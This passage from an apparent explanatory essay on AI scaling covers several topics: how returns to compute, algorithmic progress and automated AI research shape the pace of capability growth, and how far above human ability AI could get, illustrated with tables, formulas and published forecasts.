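However, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, because they have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from capability index scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than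 the extrapolations between June and October, so the two differed in growth rate as well as level.

### Task length and compute

The estimate that models trained with ten times more compute can complete tasks five times longer comes from *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, which combines METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. In the fitted line, task length grows as compute to the power of 0.694. Fitting only four GPT models gives a power of 0.509, or tasks 3.2 times longer for ten times more compute.

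Neither line separates the effect of compute from that of better methods. For example, Qwen2 72B has a much longer horizon than GPT-3.5, although it used about the same amount of compute. Horizon length correlates better with release date than with compute.

Forethought cites estimates that compute grew fourfold a year while better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of three each year. On a logarithmic scale, compute then accounts for 56 percent of the growth in effective compute. A rough correction is to assume that the models on the chart followed that pattern. With ten times more compute alone, the tasks they can complete would then become about 2.4 times longer, rather than five times. After three tenfold increases, tasks would be about 15 times longer at the lower rate and 120 times longer at the higher one.

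*METR Time Horizons* reported in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, horizons on the chart's line would grow only 2.6-fold a year. Much of the recent growth would then have come from something other than the amount of training compute, likely reinforcement learning.

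### When steps are not independent

When GPT-5 fails one of METR's tasks, it seems to lack something the task requires, so its failures on different attempts are correlated rather than independent. On tasks close to its horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had an independent, even chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed on all six for only one task in 64.

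Suppose an agent has the skills for only a fraction *q* of tasks. Its chance of success on a task of *n* steps is then *q* × *pⁿ*. If *q* is two thirds, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step has even odds of completing a task of about 29 steps, instead of 69. Cutting its error rate tenfold still lets it handle tasks about ten times longer at the same odds. But if *q* is below one half, the agent never reaches even odds, however reliable each step becomes. Retrying also doesn't help much with tasks beyond its skills.

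The formula is also wrong for agents that correct their own mistakes, but here it underestimates them. An agent that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps and repairs nine out of ten mistakes has a 50 percent chance of completing about 693 steps, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. Self-correction may explain much of the increase in horizons, which METR's original paper attributes mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. It works best when mistakes are easy to notice and undo, as they often are in programming, but an agent that sends a foolish email to a customer can't take it back.

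The effect of single-step accuracy does compound over a long task, but the rate depends on how often the agent recovers from mistakes and on whether it has the skills it needs. So we can't predict exactly how long a task an agent will complete from its accuracy on single steps alone.

### The value of linear gains

In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman makes the stronger claim that the value to society of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential". That would mean each equal step in intelligence multiplies the value by a larger factor than the last, such as 2, then 3, then 4, whereas exponential growth would multiply it by the same factor each time. This is why he expects investment to keep growing.

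If each tenfold increase in compute adds one step of intelligence, the effect on investment depends on the factor by which that step multiplies value:

| Growth in value when compute grows tenfold | Value as a power of compute | Average value per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.3 | Falls by 80 percent |
| 5 times | 0.7 | Halves |
| 10 times | 1 | Stays the same |
| 20 times | 1.3 | Doubles |

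If an agent's value were proportional to the length of the tasks it can complete, as it might be if customers paid by the hour, then a tenfold increase in compute that made those tasks five times longer would halve the value produced per unit of compute. The investment could still be profitable, but returns to compute would be diminishing. For Altman to be right, value would eventually have to rise more than tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute, and he offers no data showing that it does.

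In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord more cautiously calls it "entirely possible" that financial returns rise very quickly with technical measures of quality. If they rose fast enough to give increasing returns on investment, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. But high fixed costs could also explain why there are so few companies, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the value of intelligence.

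AI companies' revenue provides somewhat better evidence. Lewis notes that it has grown roughly exponentially while index scores rose almost linearly. That fits Ord's claim and is at least compatible with Altman's. But Altman also says that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, which leads to much more use. Some revenue growth therefore comes from cheaper models and new customers, and doesn't require an increase in intelligence.

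Competition can also make a small advantage very profitable. In Lewis's football example, the best players don't run ten times faster than ordinary professionals, but they can earn many times more because the winners take most of the rewards. Similarly, a slightly better AI model might take most of its rivals' customers. Its developer would gain a lot, but customers would gain only the small improvement over the rivals' models.

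As models' time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies found effects on software engineers' productivity ranging from a 20 percent loss to a 20 percent gain, with many caveats. The effects may have grown much larger since then. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a November 2026 METR study found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. These studies measure different things, but together they suggest that AI's practical value can stay low for a while and then rise quickly once models can take over whole tasks.

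Other tasks reward extra ability less and less. A perfect noughts and crosses player cannot improve, and the best chess programs already draw so often that tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions to get a winner. In many jobs, a step that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall pace. If programming takes half the time on a project and everything else stays the same, even instant programming only doubles the pace.

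Gains may also be concentrated in work that a computer can check, because reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise success. In METR's November update, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. A model could therefore complete much longer programming tasks without becoming much better at choosing which research is worth doing.

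## Can better algorithms change the returns to compute?

A better training method might cut the compute needed for a given ability by the same factor at every scale, so a small experiment benefits as much as the largest training run. Or it might help large models more than small ones, so each tenfold increase in compute adds more ability than before.

If returns are logarithmic, a method that is *m* times as efficient as the old one gives

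ability = *a* + *b* × log(*m* × compute)

When *m* is the same at every scale, every model gains *b* × log(*m*), and the gain per tenfold increase in compute is still *b*. When *m* grows as compute to the power *g*, the gain per tenfold increase rises to *b* × (1 + *g*).

The table uses invented numbers. The old method gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. One new method is three times as efficient as the old one at every scale. The other is only as efficient as the old one at 10²² operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so it gains 13 points each time.

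| Training compute (operations) | Old method | Three times as efficient everywhere | Advantage doubles per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 10²⁴ | 20 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| 10²⁶ | 40 | 44.8 | 52.0 |

A researcher who tried both new methods at 10²² operations would probably discard the one that is better at 10²⁶. Returns are logarithmic in all three columns, but the last column rises most steeply.

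### Ord's claim and the Transformer

Toby Ord argues in his Forethought essay that algorithmic progress has only lowered the constant factor in the compute needed for a given quality. On the estimates he uses, better methods divide that compute by about three each year, but if each step in quality took exponentially more compute before, it still does. He says computer scientists wouldn't be impressed by someone who kept lowering the constant factor in the running time of an exponential-time algorithm.

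Experiments at MIT support him on most improvements but not on the largest one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component at a time in small versions of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

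Gains that small can't add up to 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained three families of models, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters: LSTMs, modern Transformers, and "retro" Transformers with older versions of several components. The modern and retro Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate. The LSTMs improved more slowly, so the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an excess loss of 3.4 to 29 times at 2.5.

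Gundlach and colleagues then extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level that the trend among notable AI models reached in 2023. (The largest models of that year used far more.)

| Change | Efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7 times | Yes |
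| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | No |
| Total | About 3,360 times | – |

The two changes whose gains grow with compute account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At only 10¹⁶ operations, the decade's progress in methods might amount to a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

Ord therefore seems right about most of what developers have changed since 2017. The main exception is the better balance between parameters and training text, which helps more as models grow. The Transformer also made the line steeper, but the leading language models were already Transformers in the period he was writing about.

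The size of the Transformer's effect is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they set out to explain. They did not experiment with training data, and they only covered methods up to 2023, before reasoning models.

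When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the model works on each word. These models become 63 percent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about two times, which is a growth rate of zero. Nobody in this example invents anything after the first year, so the measured progress comes from adding compute to an existing method.

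Another steepening could still happen. Ord thinks much better ways of learning exist, because humans become generally intelligent without reading an entire internet of text. If someone found one, developers could use it in data centres they have already built. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that such a method may look ordinary, or even harmful, in small experiments, so finding it could take a lot of compute.

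### How fast methods are improving

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three older estimates, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of about three or four a year. Ho and colleagues, who built the capability index, later estimated a factor of about six a year.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Those Epoch AI collected for pretraining range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. The author's best guess, counting every stage of training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Therate is hard to estimate because few models have both a known training compute and comparable scores, and researchers have to make strong assumptions. One of the author's papers assumed that every company had equally good methods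 at any given time, and a critic calculated that correcting this could lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Much of this progress may come from better data, which is why the author now prefers to call it software progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain a gap that large. Over the same period, companies spent billions of dollars on training data and moved from raw web text to filtered and artificial text aimed at the tasks they care about.

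Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of a larger model called BERT and took 3 percent as much compute to train. But someone had to train BERT first, and reproducing its abilities with less compute is different from getting more ability out of the largest training runs.

Anthropic has since provided better evidence about the largest runs. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter replied to that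 post that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more, and guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less.

If that guess is right, compute explains only a small part of the progress since GPT-4. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 157.7 on Epoch AI's index, 31.5 points above GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so even a model that used 10²⁶ would have used only five times as much. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, that adds about 6 points. The other 25 points are equivalent to another 2.8 tenfold increases. Spread over the 3.2 years between the two models, they imply that methods improved about 7.5-fold a year.

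This figure is rough, because the 9 points per tenfold increase is uncertain and "methods" here includes better data and longer reasoning before each answer, but it falls between Ho and colleagues' estimate and Epoch AI's.

### Why progress over time says little about compute

Progress has sped up since developers introduced reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by 6 points a year before these models and by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

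Scores on practical work have risen even more. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, a 27-fold increase in the odds of success in 13 months.

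It is tempting to take such numbers as evidence that returns to compute are better than logarithmic. But the speed of progress is a product of two things:

points per year = points per tenfold × tenfold increases in effective compute per year

If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 9 points, a gain of 14 points a year means that effective compute grew about 36-fold a year. If each tenfold increase had instead come to add 14 points, effective compute would have needed to grow only tenfold a year. A chart of scores against dates would look the same in both cases.

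The slower, earlier trend has the same ambiguity. By Ord's figures, compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, which implies that effective compute grew 12-fold a year. At 9 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, the index should have risen by almost 10 points a year, but it rose by 6. The gain per tenfold increase may have been smaller for the best models, or their effective compute may have grown more slowly than Ord's figures would imply.

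Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. If a point on that index is worth about as much as a point on Epoch AI's, later training added as much ability as 13 times more compute would have. Gundlach and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that the switch to reasoning models was worth ten times more pretraining compute, although reasoning models also take more compute to run. So part of the faster trend probably came from a new stage of training that took little compute at first, and that part isn't evidence about the returns to pretraining.

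The size of the speedup also depends on the measure. OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a sevenfold acceleration, while scores on the capability index suggest a much milder one.

### When AI improves its own methods

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If returns are logarithmic, each improvement in ability would require ten times as much effective compute as the last, so whether progress can speed up depends on how fast effective compute can grow.

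Let ability be *I* = log(*C*), where *C* is effective compute. Suppose *C* grows at a rate *f*(*I*), measured in tenfold increases per year, which depends on how able the AI is. Multiplying *C* by ten adds one to *I*, so

d*I*/d*t* = *f*(*I*)

where d*I*/d*t* is the speed at which ability rises. The logarithm has dropped out, and everything now depends on *f*. The table starts each case at one tenfold increase a year and shows the units of ability gained.

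| What happens to the growth rate *f* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| It rises by 0.5 per unit of ability | 1.3 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| It doubles every 2 units of ability | 1.2 | 3.4 | Infinite after 2.9 years |
| It halves every 2 units of ability | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

If AI makes no difference to research, *f* is constant and ability rises linearly over time, even though effective compute grows exponentially. If *f* rises linearly with ability, ability grows exponentially. If *f* doubles with each fixed increase in ability, ability grows faster than exponentially and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, though in reality some physical or economic limit would stop it before then. Returns to effective compute are logarithmic in every row, so logarithmic returns alone can't rule out acceleration. It would also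 be hard to tell which case applied in time to do much about it, because the second and third rows are still almost identical after two years.

In the last row, ideas become harder to find and nothing makes up for it. A more realistic case has both effects. Suppose the AI's contribution doubles the speed of research with every *p* units of ability, while the remaining ideas become twice as hard to find with every *q* units. Then

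*f*(*I*) = *f*(0) × 2^(*I*/*p* − *I*/*q*)

Progress accelerates if *p* is smaller than *q*, and slows if *p* is larger. For example, *f* doubles every six units of ability if *p* = 2 and *q* = 3, and halves every six units if *p* = 3 and *q* = 2.

Researchers usually express this contest as a single number, *r*, which corresponds to *q*/*p* if research effort grows in proportion to effective compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the common way of estimating it:

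*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research

Once AI does the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, even with a fixed stock of chips, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Some assume efficiency grows only threefold a year. Tenfold growth would roughly double those estimates of *r*, because the logarithm of 10 is about twice the logarithm of 3.

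Some gains from better algorithms depend on scale, which brings the estimate back down. Over the past decade, developers discovered methods and then used them with far more compute, which made the methods look better than they would have at the original scale. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get that extra gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise ability only until training compute becomes the limit. After that, even much better algorithms bring no further gain until developers add compute.

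Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so efficiency seems to have improved by a factor of 3.3. But if the company used the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations, matching that model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵, an improvement by a factor of 2.5.

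That would lower the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore *r*, by about a quarter. Estimates of *r* are so close to 1 that even a correction this size could matter. An *r* of 1.2, for example, would become 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Davidson replies that companies probably measure their progress every few months, which leaves compute little time to grow between measurements. He would like them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

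There is some direct evidence that *f* has begun to rise. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main finding was that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

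The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts that is still updated. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed steady. Anthropic's only speedup, of about the same size, came in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

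A single doubling in speed fits both explanations. If a new training method caused it, Anthropic's scores should now rise in a straight line at the new speed, as OpenAI's did. If AI research is feeding back into itself and *r* is above 1, the speed should keep rising. A second doubling at either company without another new training method would be much stronger evidence of this feedback than the first.

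## How far above humans could AI be under each pattern?

Forecasts of the gap all rely on the same sum:

gain in ability = gain per tenfold × number of tenfold increases

The gain per tenfold increase in compute is somewhere between 1 SD, the rate from language models' exam results, and 6 SDs, the highest rate from brain size and IQ. The number of tenfold increases is at least as uncertain, because it depends on how much time developers have and where they can get energy.

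### How many tenfold increases are left?

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) roughly estimated how far effective compute could grow if physics were the only limit.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 13 |
| Better chips | 6 | 19 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 24 |
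| More chips, with all of the sun's energy | 9 | 33 |

Davidson and colleagues base their software estimate on the brain. They put a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations and assume that a future model would use 10²⁹, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a gain of five orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for surpassing the brain, since people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution searched blindly for good designs. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

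The assumption of 10²⁹ now looks high. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. If AI that matched people needed only 10²⁶, the brain would be just two orders of magnitude more efficient, and the range for software would fall to 6 to 14, because developers would already have made some of the possible efficiency gains.

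The estimate for chips uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. If each operation erases about ten bits, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. Current kinds of chip could become only about 100 times more efficient.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total supply about 3,000-fold.

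Money limits compute long before the supply of sunlight does. If a training run costs $1 billion, three tenfold increases in compute at constant prices would bring the cost to $1 trillion, about 1 percent of world output. Going much further would require cheaper computation or a far larger economy.

Another estimate, which leaves out software, is that computers using all of the sun's output could do about 25 orders of magnitude more computation than today's AI chips. This is higher than the table's equivalent figure of 20 because it allows for reversible computing, which could avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing information. Building such a system would be slow, because lifting the material of the giant planets out of their gravity would take centuries even with the sun's entire output.

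### Six tenfold increases in one year

Ryan Greenblatt's median forecast for Redwood Research is that better software would increase effective compute by six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, at a company going as fast as it can. That is about five years of progress at the earlier rate. He assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and 1.2 standard deviations of ability.

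| | At full automation | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability compared with the best people | 0.5 to 1 SD below | About 6 SDs above |

Greenblatt rounds generously. Six steps multiply the number of copies by 729 and the speed by 3.8, which gives 2.8 billion workers. He attributes only a factor of 5 in the initial 50-fold speed to faster thinking. The other factors are 3 for working around the clock, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for flexible use of computing power, and he rounds the product down from 60 to 50.

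In a profession with 2 million members, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median. An AI 6 SDs above the best person would be 11 SDs above the median. Greenblatt thinks human variation ends at 7 to 9 SDs, so this AI would be better than any possible person, though "perhaps not by a huge qualitative margin" on most tasks.

He also measures ability by rank. Going from the 1,000th-best engineer to the 100th-best is a tenfold improvement, and he guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves rank 20-fold. For someone who is already the best, a tenfold improvement means being the best on ten Earths. After six such improvements, the AI would match the best professional from a million Earths. On a bell curve, that is only about 2 SDs above the best person on one Earth, so the choice between two reasonable ways of extending the human range changes the answer by a factor of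 three.

Greenblatt prefers standard deviations (SDs) to rank for measuring abilities well beyond the human range, because of Go. He thinks the best Go program trainable with 10²⁵ operations would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, although it would use only 3 to 8 orders of magnitude more compute than programs needed to overtake people. Rank may work better near the top of the human range, where AI has improved more slowly than we would expect from SDs.

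As a check, he supposes that AI takes two years to go from the level of a median researcher at an AI company to that of the best few, about 3 SDs higher. At that rate, five more years of progress would add 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 from the other method. But AI might already be speeding up research during those two years. If the two years contained three years' worth of ordinary progress, five more years of ordinary progress would add only 5 SDs.

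Other forecasters doubt that progress will speed up so much. In a survey by METR (2025), experts gave a median probability of 20.5 percent to a threefold acceleration, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 18 percent. Greenblatt's median forecast is a fivefold acceleration. The forecasts don't directly conflict, because METR asked people to assume only that AI beat human researchers at month-long projects, which is less than full automation.

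### Forecasts in IQ points

The guess of 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute, which came from comparing test questions, leads to a forecast of IQs around 300 to 500 in the early 2030s. The best models scored about 125 on unpublished IQ questions in mid-2026. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, they would reach 375 in five years. The range around the guess is 25 to 100 points per tenfold increase, which would put them between 250 and 625. If scores instead kept rising by 15 points a year, as they have on actual IQ tests, they would reach only 200.

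The forecast of 300 to 500 is most plausible for mathematics and programming, where computers can generate new problems and check the answers. Progress in geology or creative writing might be slower, because models would need training data better than anything people have written.

The same rate implies that no computer in the solar system could have an IQ much above 2,000. Twenty-five orders of magnitude of hardware and energy would add 1,250 points, and another 13 from software would add 650. This ceiling is only as reliable as the rate. It would be about 1,100 at 25 points per tenfold increase and about 3,900 at 100 points.

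### The same sums at the steeper rate

The table multiplies three of the rates by different amounts of growth in effective compute. Each entry is the number of SDs gained.

| Growth in effective compute | 1.2 SDs per tenfold (Greenblatt's forecast) | 3.3 SDs (test questions) | 6 SDs (brain size, highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 7 | 20 | 36 |
| 13 (all the software gains) | 16 | 43 | 78 |
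| 24 (limits on Earth) | 29 | 79 | 144 |
| 33 (limits with all of the sun's energy) | 40 | 109 | 198 |

Returns are logarithmic in every column, but at the highest brain-size rate, one year of fast software progress would add 36 SDs, nearly as much as all the sun's energy would add at Greenblatt's rate.

The last column is probably too high, since most of Greenblatt's corrections lower the rate of 6 SDs per order of magnitude. At 2 SDs per order of magnitude, the bottom of his range, six orders of magnitude would add 12 SDs.

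AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is at least twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't use IQ. If the best person is 5 SDs above the median professional, superintelligence starts 10 SDs above the best person. An AI that began 1 SD below the best person would need about nine tenfold increases to reach that level at Greenblatt's rate, but only two at the highest brain-size rate. Greenblatt's AI would therefore not be superintelligent by this definition at the end of the year.

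### Does an IQ of 1,000 mean anything?

An IQ score ranks a person against a population whose average is 100. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, and 76 billion is more than the number of people alive. An IQ of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above average, or one person in 10⁷⁸⁴. No test can measure that, because there is nobody to compare the result with.

The number entered debates about AI partly through genetics. The physicist Stephen Hsu supposes in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that about 10,000 gene variants affect intelligence and that their effects simply add up. One SD then corresponds to about 100 variants (the square root of 10,000), so a person with every favourable variant would be about 100 SDs above average. Scott Alexander converts this to an IQ of "1000 or so" in Slate Star Codex's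 *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, though 15 points per SD would give 1,600.

Hsu's more detailed example gives a much smaller number. In it, the average person has 1,000 harmful variants, and someone 3 SDs above average has 900. Removing all 1,000 would therefore add about 30 SDs, for an IQ of roughly 550.

Plant breeding provides some support for gains this large. After more than 100 generations of selection, the difference in oil content between high-oil and low-oil maize was 32 times the original SD. But breeders can weigh the oil to see what each extra SD amounts to, and Hsu has no such measure for intelligence. Nearly everyone in his example also has between 900 and 1,100 harmful variants, and a linear relationship over that range is weak evidence of what would happen at zero.

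Contests could give very high IQ scores some meaning. Suppose a mind with an IQ of 200 reliably beats one with an IQ of 100, a mind with 300 reliably beats one with 200, and so on up to 1,000. The difference between two scores would then show how many of these steps separate the two minds. The number of possible steps would depend on the contest, with few in noughts and crosses but possibly many in designing weapons or companies.

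Even an IQ score within the human range is less informative about an AI than about a person. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI's excellent performance on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming it has broad abilities beyond that kind of task.

### How many standard deviations separate people from chimpanzees?

Nobody knows how far above humans AI could be. Chimpanzees can't take IQ tests, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that we have no general measure of performance that is meaningful across all possible minds.

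Alexander shows that the choice of measure can easily reverse a comparison. Encephalization quotient, which corrects brain size for body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, and people score three times as high as chimpanzees, so the step from mouse to chimpanzee seems larger. But if we subtract the scores instead, the step from chimpanzee to human is larger, at 5 points compared with 2.

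We can instead compare the range of human ability with the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky has argued that the difference between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the differences between species. Alexander once found this convincing, but came to doubt it because chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, which suggests that the human range is wide.

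Chess may exaggerate the human range, since people who don't look even one move ahead play about as badly as possible. But Alexander also finds a wide range in brain volume. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450, while the smallest was 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's. He wonders whether Einstein might be as far above the least able people as they are above chimpanzees. On a logarithmic scale, though, the human range in that sample is a little over a third of the distance between the smallest human brain and a typical chimpanzee's.

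The next table shows what this disagreement implies for AI. Its figures are based on a human range of 8 SDs, from 3 below average to 5 above, and an AI that starts at 4 above average. The last two columns show the AI's distance above an average person after six tenfold increases, in multiples of the distance from a chimpanzee to an average person.

| Human range compared with the distance from its bottom to chimpanzees | Chimpanzee to average person | AI at 1.2 SDs per tenfold | AI at 6 SDs per tenfold |
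|---|---|---|---|
| Equally wide | 11 SDs | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| One tenth as wide | 83 SDs | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If Alexander's suggestion is right, Greenblatt's AI would be as far above an average person as that person is above a chimpanzee. If the human range is narrow, AI would get only half that far in a year, even at the highest brain-size rate. These distances are illustrations, and an SD may not mean the same thing that far from the average, but they show that "6 SDs above the best human" could mean either a modest gap or an enormous one.

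One reason to expect a modest gap between humans and AI is that people can understand things far beyond their own powers. Vinding quotes an argument that physics, economics, game theory and information theory would still apply to a computer the size of the solar system, so people can describe its limits. Chimpanzees can do nothing comparable for human technology. But people can know a system's limits without understanding what it does, just as a chess player can know exactly how much computation a program performs without knowing why it made a particular move.

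A gain of 36 SDs, however, would be more than four times the whole human range in the table. A mind that far ahead would very likely do more than what clever people do with fewer mistakes. It might use concepts that people could not learn, just as people use numbers that chimpanzees cannot represent.

The value of a larger gap also depends on the task. Greenblatt points out that the best AI researchers seem to achieve much more than typical ones, which suggests that extra ability stays valuable up to the top of the human range. But he thinks returns could diminish steeply soon above that range, and that in some fields being 6 standard deviations better than the best person might not help much.

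### Speed and numbers

An AI only slightly better than the best people could still get far more done, because it could think faster and run in many copies. At 200 times human speed, it could do a year's work in less than two days.

Physics allows much greater speeds, because transistors switch far faster than neurons fire. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* calculates that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if doing the work of one neural firing took 1,000 transistor steps in a row. It also gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example of people who dominated others through fairly small advantages in technology and planning, with no difference in brain size. (Disease and local allies helped them too.)

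Running many copies of an AI can partly substitute for greater ability. If one attempt in a million at a very hard problem succeeds, a thousand independent attempts have about a one in a thousand chance of at least one success. On the logistic curve for IQ questions, where each SD multiplies the odds by about 3.7, an AI would need about 5 more SDs of ability to have the same chance in a single attempt.

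That is the most a thousand copies could add. They would probably add less, because copies of the same model tend to fail on the same problems, and someone has to recognise the one correct answer among a thousand. Extra attempts also don't help when each one has no chance of success, which is why a million chimpanzees would not prove a theorem.

Waiting for experiments limits the benefit of thinking faster. If researchers spend a tenth of a project waiting for results, thinking 200 times faster makes the whole project about 9.6 times faster. AI Futures Project expects the computing power available for experiments to limit AI research in this way, so that further improvements in automated coding matter less and less.

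Greater ability can ease this limit, because a better researcher learns more from each experiment. AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste and tests whether improvements in taste alone could keep progress accelerating. In its median case they can't, because each doubling of the research speedup takes 20 percent longer than the last. Doublings get faster in 38 percent of its simulations. Across all simulations, the time from an AI that matches the best human researchers to superintelligence ranges from months to much longer, and some runs stall until developers add more compute.

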